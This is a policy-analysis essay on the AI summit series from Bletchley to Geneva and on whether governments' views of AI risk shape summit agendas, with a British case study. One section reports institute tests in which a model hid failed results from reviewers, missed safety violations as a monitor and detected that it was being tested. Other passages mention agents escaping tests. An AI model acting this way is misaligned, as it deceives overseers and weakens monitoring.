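The host of an AI summit chooses its name, themes and guests, decides which sessions the leaders attend, and writes the first draft of the declaration. When the series began, it had no permanent secretariat or fixed membership to limit these choices. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the series in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* as an "improvised sequence" that relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly and get promises from its guests.

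The host has much less control over the results. It cannot make another government sign, and companies decide for themselves what to promise. It therefore helps to keep four things apart:

- the agenda, meaning the subjects the host selects
- the programme, meaning the sessions where people discuss them
- the declaration that governments sign
- the commitments that companies make, usually in a separate document

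At Seoul, for example, China's government signed none of the official texts, but the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the companies' commitments.

Governments settle most of a summit declaration beforehand, so speeches at the summit have little effect on it. The Council of the EU sent its member states the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. It circulated the New Delhi text, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the date on the final version, which differs only in small corrections. A declaration is therefore better evidence of what diplomats could agree on in the weeks before a summit than of what anyone discussed there.

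### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On 4 September 2023, Britain published five objectives for the first summit: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for countries to work together on them, safety measures for companies, joint research on subjects such as evaluation, and a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good.

The programme followed the agenda closely. About 150 people attended, and the first day's roundtables began with the misuse of frontier AI. Seven leading developers had published their safety policies a few days earlier, so participants had something specific to discuss. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

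Participants at Bletchley disagreed about which risks should come first. Some suggested that AI's wider effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants on both days also wanted governments to tackle existing harms, such as bias and disinformation, as energetically as the risks of future models. Britain had not built its agenda around existing harms, but participants did discuss them, so the later complaint that Bletchley ignored them is unfair to the discussion.

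The declaration was more cautious than the host's summary. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" rather than loss of control, and did not mention extinction. They did say that AI could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

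China signed the declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU, which was a diplomatic success for Britain. The declaration required no signatory to change a law or test a model. Governments resolved to identify the risks they were all concerned about and to develop policies for them, while recognising that their approaches might differ.

The Chinese government had agreed about the danger but took no part in the testing plan made on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part in the session on testing, with Google and Google DeepMind counted separately. The governments accepted that frontier models should be tested before and after release for risks to national security, public safety and society. They planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be available, if they could do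 so safely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

Participants also discussed much stricter measures, including presuming a model dangerous until proven safe and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI used in critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to such ideas in South Korea and France, but the texts that governments signed there include neither measure. Only a weaker version of the first measure survived, in the promises companies made at Seoul.

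### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. Britain co-chaired the summit, so the change was not a break with the first host. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, presidents and prime ministers met online on the first day to discuss innovation, inclusivity and the promises made at Bletchley, and ministers met the next day to discuss safety, as well as sustainability and resilience.

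The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Innovation and inclusivity were new themes. In a longer statement, ministers said they wanted to promote innovation by helping small firms and universities get access to AI resources, and by supporting AI use in manufacturing, logistics and finance. On inclusivity, they wanted to share AI's benefits more equally, teach more people to use it, and involve developing countries in decisions about it.

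The ministers were also more specific about loss of control than the governments at Bletchley had been. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the governments' texts, they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for example through deception, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission. Ministers from 27 countries, including France and India, and from the EU signed. Less than nine months later, the French envoy said there was no evidence of such a risk. The two positions are only barely compatible, because the ministers had also asked for more data.

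China signed neither text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future. It later signed the Paris statement.

The ministers' most ambitious plan was to identify risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives real help to a group trying to make a chemical weapon. If governments agreed on a threshold, a company could not move its own limit whenever a new model came close to it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", which was stronger than the ministers' wording.

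The Paris statement contained no thresholds. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still listed them as a next step for the summit series. The governments had set themselves a difficult technical problem with a nine-month deadline and had not assigned anyone to solve it.

### What the companies did after Seoul

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. The commitments are voluntary but surprisingly strict. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that cannot bring the risks below its thresholds must "not develop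 or deploy a model or system at all".

However, each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose two developers find that their new models can guide a chemistry student through most of the steps in making a nerve agent. If one has set its threshold at "substantial help" and the other at "complete instructions", the first must hold its model back until it has better safeguards, while the second can release on schedule without breaking its commitments. The commitments encourage companies to ask governments for advice on where to set the thresholds, but do not require them to follow it.

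By May 2025, three months after the deadline, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had still not done so. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), but also five companies from elsewhere.

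The published frameworks are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be natural in such a young field. But they also found it difficult to predict from the frameworks what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. This matters more as legislators begin to build the frameworks into reporting laws.

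It is also hard to check whether companies follow their published frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends that companies let outsiders check, and names Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as two that have promised to do so.

The commitments had substance, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many frameworks contain "if-then" rules, which require a specific response when a model reaches a set level of capability. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings. Three leading developers also strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons that year, which is the kind of response such rules require. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them, so the summit probably deserves more credit for the frameworks of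 companies that followed their example.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its event the AI Action Summit. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists its five themes as AI in the public interest, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and international governance. Safety had been the subject of the whole Bletchley summit, but in Paris it shared a single workstream with trust and security.

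The guest list also changed, with participants from over 100 countries representing charities, companies and universities as well as governments. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the format to the UN's annual climate conferences. It also describes the event as a successful fundraiser and a chance for President Macron to present a "third way" between American and Chinese leadership. The €109 billion of investment pledges he had announced the day before served both purposes.

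The final statement's six priorities include wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and working on transparency. They did not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control.

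They also left out the International AI Safety Report, which governments had requested at Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues had published it in time for the summit, with British and French forewords presenting it as a foundation for the discussions there. The statement instead mentions a planned scientific panel at the UN. France may have thought that countries that had not been at Bletchley would see a UN body as more legitimate. But 58 governments still endorsed a text on AI that did not respond to the report's evidence.

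The French did not get everything they wanted either. Their organiser, Anne Bouverot, had called for the World AI Organization and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, but neither is in the statement. A host can put a proposal on the agenda, but other governments still have to agree to it and fund it.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the summit's second day, 11 February. He said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, but added that not every safety concern would "go out the window". He criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of technology and warned other countries against cooperating with China on AI. He also suspected that large companies were asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, much as Yann LeCun had argued in 2023.

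The speech was the clearest sign of how far American policy had moved since Bletchley. The statement was already finished, so the speech mainly affected how people understood the summit. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, treats the speech as typical of a wider shift "from safety to action".

The United States and Britain both refused to sign. *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety*, from the American think tank CEPA, gives two quite different reasons for both countries together, that the statement would slow innovation and that it did not do enough on security. The innovation complaint fits Vance's speech. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security.

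Britain's official complaint was that the Paris statement was too weak on some of the dangers that had been central at Bletchley. Refusing to sign it also spared Keir Starmer a public disagreement with the new administration in Washington. Three days later, the British government announced a new name for its institute. This supports both explanations, since the name stressed security and seems to have been partly meant for an American audience.

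China did sign. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. (The Élysée's own release of the statement (2025) reached the same number of countries by counting Estonia twice and leaving out Cambodia.)

### Was the wider agenda a mistake?

The Paris summit dismayed people who worked on AI safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written by one of them, says the safety community had expected the host to respect the process that began at Bletchley, even if priorities shifted, and admits that "they were wrong." The author had underestimated how quickly politicians were changing their priorities after the 2024 elections. DFRLab concluded that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide, although it expected work on safety to continue.

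Others thought the change was overdue. An article on eTrade for all, a UN-backed site about digital trade, called the Paris summit a success because it had moved the debate from risk, Bletchley's focus, to innovation and the public good. On this view, Paris took up problems that every country has, such as jobs, energy and access to technology, rather than dangers that most governments could do little about.

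Paris probably served more countries. Its statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, and the founding members of its new platform for public interest AI included Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India and Chile. A government without a frontier developer can contribute little to discussions of how to test unreleased models, but it may urgently need data in its own languages or computers for its universities.

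The evidence that Paris did more about present harms is mixed. It was the first of these summits where participants discussed AI's energy use together, and its statement supports a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. But the Paris statement doesn't mention fairness, privacy or bias, all of which the Bletchley Declaration names, even though the Bletchley summit was supposedly concerned only with the distant future.

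Velasco and colleagues had warned about the drawbacks of a wider agenda before the summit began. No other international forum was dedicated to the most capable AI systems, while several already dealt with jobs, development or online information. If the summits took on these subjects too, they might be drawn into old arguments, such as how to regulate social media. In their memo, they proposed two tracks, one for countries and companies at the frontier to discuss advanced AI, and one for a larger group to discuss AI in the public interest.

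That might have preserved both kinds of discussion, but it would have kept most countries out of the talks about frontier risks. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or helped somebody make a virus, could harm people in Nairobi as easily as in London. A better argument for a small group is that it can agree faster, provided it reports to everyone else.

### New Delhi, February 2026

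India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, took that summit's agenda further in the same direction. It organised the AI Impact Summit around three "Sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "Chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources more widely, and economic growth.

Only the trustworthiness pillar had an obvious place for frontier risks. The Indian government had called this pillar "Safe and Trusted AI" when planning the summit, but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The change may have made the text easier for the United States to sign, since the Trump administration had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

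In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments said that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the value of technical solutions, voluntary industry measures and policies that allow innovation. They also welcomed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice that could help a small country test a chatbot before using it in hospitals. The declaration does not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier AI.

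In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, frontier companies promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to evaluate models better in different languages and cultures (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Both commitments are useful, particularly in India, where a model's safeguards may work in English and fail in Tamil. Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither limits what a company may build or release.

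The declaration came out a day late, on Saturday evening. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a week big on investment but "thinner on binding commitments". The summit disappointed some people who had hoped middle powers would use it to loosen American and Chinese companies' hold on AI.

The New Delhi Declaration was still the most diplomatically successful text of the series. The Indian public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations at the close, and the final list has 90 countries plus the EU and IFAD, the UN's agricultural development fund. The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it. One reason is probably that it did not require them to do anything, as the word "voluntary" appears ten times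 in about three pages.

### The four declarations compared

| Text | Catastrophic risk or loss of control | Economic themes | Signatories | A promise, and what became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | Rules should be proportionate and support innovation | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The International AI Safety Report followed. |
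| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement, 2024 | Not in the leaders' text; ministers mention chemical and biological weapons and models that evade oversight | Innovation is one of three main themes | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris. Still only a next step in July 2025. |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None | Access, jobs, competition, sustainable growth | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China; not the US or UK | Start a UN dialogue on AI governance. It first met in July 2026. |
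| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None | Most of the text | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, including the US, UK and China | Almost nothing specific enough to check |

In a short comparison of the declarations, CEPA points out that the Bletchley text repeats "risk" and "safety" and describes particular threats from frontier systems, while the New Delhi text uses neither word. "Risk", including the plural and "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. CEPA sees a gradual shift from treating AI as a hazard to treating it as an economic asset, culminating in New Delhi.

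The shift away from extreme risks was real, but somewhat less gradual than *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* suggests. Seoul did add innovation to the agenda, which the paper reads as a subtle sign of the change to come. But the text the ministers signed there shows no loss of interest in extreme risks, and it was more precise about loss of control than the governments had been at Bletchley. The Paris statement then left out loss of control altogether.

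Word counts are also limited evidence because governments that want a text everyone can sign will remove whatever anyone objects to. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley text, which is largely about risk, and the New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "risk". Their signatures therefore reveal little about which subjects either government wanted to discuss. France and India were not the only governments to turn away from risk. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, found that a G7 statement after the Paris summit had also dropped most of the group's earlier concerns about global AI risks. The statement focused mainly on pressure on power grids and countries being left behind.

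### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the next summit, at Geneva's Palexpo conference centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the two priorities are to use AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and to encourage its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe" is back in the official description, but it applies to how people use AI. It does not easily cover an agent that breaks out of its developer's test environment before anyone has used it.

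The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help set the summit's scientific and strategic direction, persuade important people to take part, and suggest what the summit might achieve. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that she will lead efforts to carry out the government's plan, and that the government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the event. CERN depends on cooperation between many governments, so her experience there may be useful if the summit takes up shared research or testing. Her appointment does not show how much attention the summit will give to loss of control.

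A speech in July 2026 gives some idea of Swiss priorities. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, addressed the first UN dialogue on AI governance on behalf of about 40 countries. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). For the 2027 summit, he said Switzerland wanted to stress the participation of all countries, including developing ones, and to connect rules more closely with science and practical uses. These priorities are closer to the Paris agenda than to Bletchley's.

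The agenda could still change. The Swiss government says it deliberately left the framework open to new developments, and it published the outline in August 2026, before the UN Security Council had discussed loss of control. It is also planning preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can suggest subjects. A government that wants shared risk thresholds back on the agenda would do well to raise them there, because the declaration will probably be finished before the leaders arrive in June.

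## Does a government's view of existential risk explain its summit agenda?

Britain took existential risk seriously in 2023 and hosted a summit about safety. France played the risk down in 2025 and hosted a summit about investment, jobs and access to technology. The obvious explanation is that each host's view of the risk shaped its agenda. That explanation has three premises:

1. The host controls the agenda.
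2. The host chooses subjects by how serious it thinks the risks are.
3. A host with another view would have chosen other subjects.

The first premise, that the host sets the agenda, would be doubtful if the same subjects came up whoever was hosting, or if powerful guests regularly had subjects added or removed. The second, that the host's view of existential risk shapes its choice of subjects, would be doubtful if a host feared loss of control but left it off the agenda, or doubted the risk but put it on. Testing the second premise requires evidence of the host's view other than the agenda, such as its budget or laws, because otherwise the argument is circular.

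The third premise is the hardest to test because nobody can rerun a summit with a different host. The closest substitutes are a single forum that changes hosts and a single country whose government is replaced or changes its view.

### One forum, three hosts

The four AI summits fit the argument fairly well, but Britain, South Korea, France and India also differ in their companies, allies and wealth. Four cases are too few to separate these causes. The G20 provides another test, because its members stay much the same while the presidency passes to a different country each year.

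South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025, and the leaders' declaration from Johannesburg treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive and sustainable development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The United States took no part. It held the presidency in 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reported that on 2 September the G20's innovation ministers, including those of Britain and China, agreed a statement on pro-innovation policy and workforce development. The meeting also produced the "Carolina Principles", which TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes as a success for American deregulation. Britain, the next host, has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda.

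Three hosts have chosen three quite different themes, which is good evidence for the first premise. But the host has less control over the wording. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found that the language of competition, race and rivalry never appeared in passages on AI governance. Governments that have to agree on a text evidently avoid some language regardless of who hosts.

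The evidence for the second premise is mixed. President Trump has called warnings about existential risk from AI a "HOAX", so one would expect the American agenda to omit them. But his administration had locked down two Anthropic models over security fears less than three months before the ministers met, and it still used the meeting to argue against new regulators. South Africa may also be a counterexample. Its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI ten months after hosting a G20 about development. Either the incidents of that summer changed his mind, or he had been worried all along and put development first, in which case his agenda did not follow his view of the risk.

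### Three British governments

Comparing governments within Britain removes many of the differences between countries.

| Prime minister | View of extreme risks | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, until July 2024 | Urgent to study, too early to regulate | Bletchley Park, 2023; co-chaired Seoul, 2024 | Safety of frontier AI |
| Keir Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | Possible but not pressing; mainly a security matter | None | None |
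| Andy Burnham, since July 2026 | Not a priority at first; loss of control urgent by November | G20, November 2027 | Global standards and human control |

Starmer never hosted a summit, which leaves a large gap in the comparison. The closest he came to choosing an agenda was refusing to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits", and the British government also thought it too weak on national security. But refusing to sign does not show that his government would have planned a summit about loss of control. Starmer's record suggests he would have chosen growth and security, though this is a guess.

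Sunak and Burnham, from opposing parties, both chose safety. They may have had similar views, or both may have been responding to conditions in Britain that had stayed the same. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes British policy as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the AI Security Institute gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". Any prime minister who wanted a subject on which other countries would listen to Britain might have picked AI safety.

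Burnham's first four months are a better test, because his view changed while almost everything else about Britain stayed the same. Shortly before Burnham took office, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe asked people around him about their plans, and reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority". Burnham's team wanted to use AI to improve public services, spread its economic benefits beyond London, and reduce dependence on the United States in a way they had yet to define. Manthorpe wondered whether this attitude would survive an AI shock.

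Burnham has since said that he needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis. The article also reports that some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful when he said how quickly the issue had grown, presumably because they had seen it coming.

By late September, Burnham's view and his agenda had changed. He told reporters on the eve of the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. He said that warnings from people who knew about the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He thought Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with the institute's expertise, could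 make it an "honest broker".

Burnham then told the General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. According to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), he wanted common principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they needed to prepare for AI and keep its development safe. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) adds that he wanted governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions.

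The best evidence for the third premise is that the same prime minister had a different view in July and was planning to use AI for other things. This isn't proof, since he may not have chosen any theme for the G20 before September.

France changed its agenda in a similar way, under the same president, between the Paris summit and the UN Security Council meeting it convened in September 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI discussions at the G7 summit France hosted at Évian in June 2026 covered child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The change therefore seems to have come after June. But the French case is weaker evidence than the British one because the Security Council deals with threats to peace, so France could hardly have devoted the meeting to jobs.

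### The letter of 29 November

Two months after his UN speech, Burnham began using much stronger language. In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day the AI Security Institute's directors sent him a four-page letter, and on Monday he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

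In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, directors de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote about AI systems that do AI research. The institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, defines "recursive self-improvement" as the complete automation of that research, with no human intervention. Companies have not reached this point. AI agents write code and run experiments, and some propose ideas, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

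The argument in the letter has three steps. AI that does more of the research could produce more capable models sooner, leaving less time to test each one. People would also see less of how each model was developed, making development harder to monitor as it sped up. Current safety methods might not work on more capable models. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the directors as saying that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

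The letter also gave figures on how far automation had gone. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows AI working without people. A company can also run up a large computing bill on experiments that teach it little. But the increase Anthropic reported over six months would worry anyone who expected to have years to prepare.

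Faisal also describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The higher rate is odd, because the extra information should have helped. These misses matter because companies increasingly use AI to check other AI systems. In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

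The letter is best read as expert judgement supported by a few measurements. The primer is more balanced and mentions reasons progress might slow down.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a "tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a press release from the same day, he urged countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

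- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- **Independent verification:** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

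The institute had just told Burnham that nobody could guarantee a model would act as intended, so no frontier model meets the first guardrail if it is read literally. Enforcing that reading would halt the release of new models, which Burnham has not proposed. A looser version would require only that people can notice a problem and intervene, and most developers would say they already meet that requirement.

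The guardrails are also milder than the warning that prompted them. If the danger is that AI will soon build its own successors, the most direct remedy is to limit how much AI research companies can automate. Three civil society groups asked governments for such a limit in September, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), but the guardrails don't include one. They also don't explicitly require testing before release, which the Finnish and Norwegian leaders had called for. The British proposals may become more demanding, since the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

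Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The recent Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The press release didn't give the amount for testing. He has been more cautious about legislation, preferring international agreement to a British AI law despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

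Burnham warned about losing control of AI, not about extinction. He told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and didn't say whether people could regain control once they had lost it. The claim that a host's view of existential risk explains its agenda may therefore be too narrow. In Burnham's case, the relevant view is about loss of control, which could be temporary.

### Did the institute change the prime minister's mind?

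The letter does not appear to have caused Burnham's plan. His public call came one day after the letter, but he had already announced the plan for a global AI agreement at the G20 in September. In early November he told The Economist that global standards for AI would be the theme of the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Budget money also predates the letter.

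Much of the compact's content was not new either. Judging by news reports of his September speeches, Burnham already wanted transparency, access for governments, and AI that served good purposes, aims that correspond roughly to three of the four guardrails. Human control and the fear of recursive self-improvement had been the least prominent ideas, but both were central to the letter. This suggests that the institute's advice made the plan more urgent and shifted its focus.

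Even this is uncertain, because other people were giving him similar warnings. The heads of two leading AI companies had spoken to him the day before the letter. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei said publicly at the UN in September that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He said this the day after Burnham's own UN speech, so it can't have prompted Burnham's plan. The timing of the letter also suggests that its writers expected him to use it. The letter is dated a Sunday, and Downing Street published it on the Monday afternoon, about ten minutes after the press release that announced it. The institute had probably given him the main findings privately before then.

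In the 1980s and 1990s, the political scientist Peter Haas studied networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and how to solve it. He argued that these networks have most influence when leaders are uncertain. If this happened in Britain, Burnham should have begun to use the experts' concepts after they advised him. He did so in November, when he warned of "Recursive Self Improvement", whereas in September he had spoken more generally about warnings. As a former mayor of Manchester, he is unlikely to have come up with the phrase by himself.

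But an institute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to put loss of control on the international agenda. Finland and Norway don't belong to the International Network, yet their leaders launched a more demanding call than Burnham's. The United States has an institute, but its government rejects global rules.

The institute's influence may matter more over several years. Sunak created it in 2023 because he was worried about frontier AI, and Starmer kept it. It then gave Burnham evidence about the risks and a reason to think Britain could lead on them. Governments' views and their institutions thus influenced each other, and Burnham, as prime minister in 2026, was partly responding to Sunak's decision.

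### Five rival explanations

**Economic interests** best explain the agendas of the Paris summit and the American G20. France used its summit to announce investment, and the United States has the most to lose from rules on frontier developers. This explanation works less well for Burnham. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some British data centre projects face 15-year waits for a grid connection, and industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. A host concerned mainly with growth would have had good reason to focus the 2027 summit on energy and investment. Britain does have an economic interest in selling its expertise in testing AI, but it had the same interest in July, before Burnham changed his mind.

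The wish to include more countries explains much of the agenda at the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in a consultation before its first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A host that wants many governments to sign will therefore tend to put access and training on the agenda.

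However, hosts can cover these subjects without dropping extreme risks. Quartz reported that Britain and its partners announced a $100 million fund at Bletchley to help African countries share in AI's benefits, including work on 46 African languages. The September 2026 call also combined these subjects with extreme risks. Inclusion therefore explains what hosts added better than it explains what France and India left out.

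**The change of government in the United States** came shortly before the Paris summit, which RUSI saw as an adjustment to "post-election political realities". The change may well have affected the summit's atmosphere and final text, but the French AI Commission had proposed most of the summit's subjects in March 2024, eight months before the American election. American politics probably had more influence on India's choice of words in 2026. It can't explain why Britain and France began to talk about loss of control that autumn, because the same administration was in office and objected to global rules.

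**New capabilities and incidents** best explain the timing of that change. AI agents escaped from tests in the summer, and by late September Britain, France, Finland and Norway had all raised the subject at the UN. But extreme risks all but disappeared from the summits between 2023 and 2025, even though AI became much more capable in that period. American ministers also knew about the summer's incidents but still chose deregulation as their theme.

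The American political scientist John Kingdon's theory of agenda-setting can explain this. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that a subject reaches the top of the agenda when people recognise a problem, somebody has already worked out a proposal, and the political situation is favourable. An incident provides only the problem. In September 2026 Britain also had an institute that could draft standards and a new prime minister who needed an agenda for the country's G20 presidency. The American administration had the same problem but was politically committed to avoiding new rules.

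Kingdon's theory is compatible with the argument that a host's view shapes the agenda, because incidents can alter an agenda by changing the host's view, as seems to have happened with Burnham. The two explanations would conflict if a government put loss of control on the agenda after an incident without changing its view, perhaps because voters demanded it.

**Each host's need for a theme of its own** is the hardest explanation to disprove. It explains why the titles changed (safety, action, impact), but not why a host chose one new theme over another. Burnham's choice is new compared with the American G20 but not compared with Bletchley. He seems to want a distinctive legacy. Enikos reports that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who persuaded rich countries to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. That ambition would explain why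 Burnham wanted a large international agreement, but he could have sought one on another subject.

The host's view therefore seems to matter most for whether extreme risks are on the agenda. The Bletchley agenda and Burnham's change of plan are hard to explain without it. The reason for the Paris agenda is less clear, because France's doubts about extreme risks and its interest in investment both favoured the same agenda. The other explanations account better for which other subjects are on the programme and what wording governments accept.

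### What to expect in 2027

The Geneva summit in June and the Manchester summit in November should be useful to compare, because they are only five months apart and their hosts have described different priorities. The Swiss may also want to avoid repeating the agenda of the second UN dialogue on AI governance, which will take place in New York in May.

| Explanation | Geneva, June 2027 | Manchester, November 2027 |
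|---|---|---|
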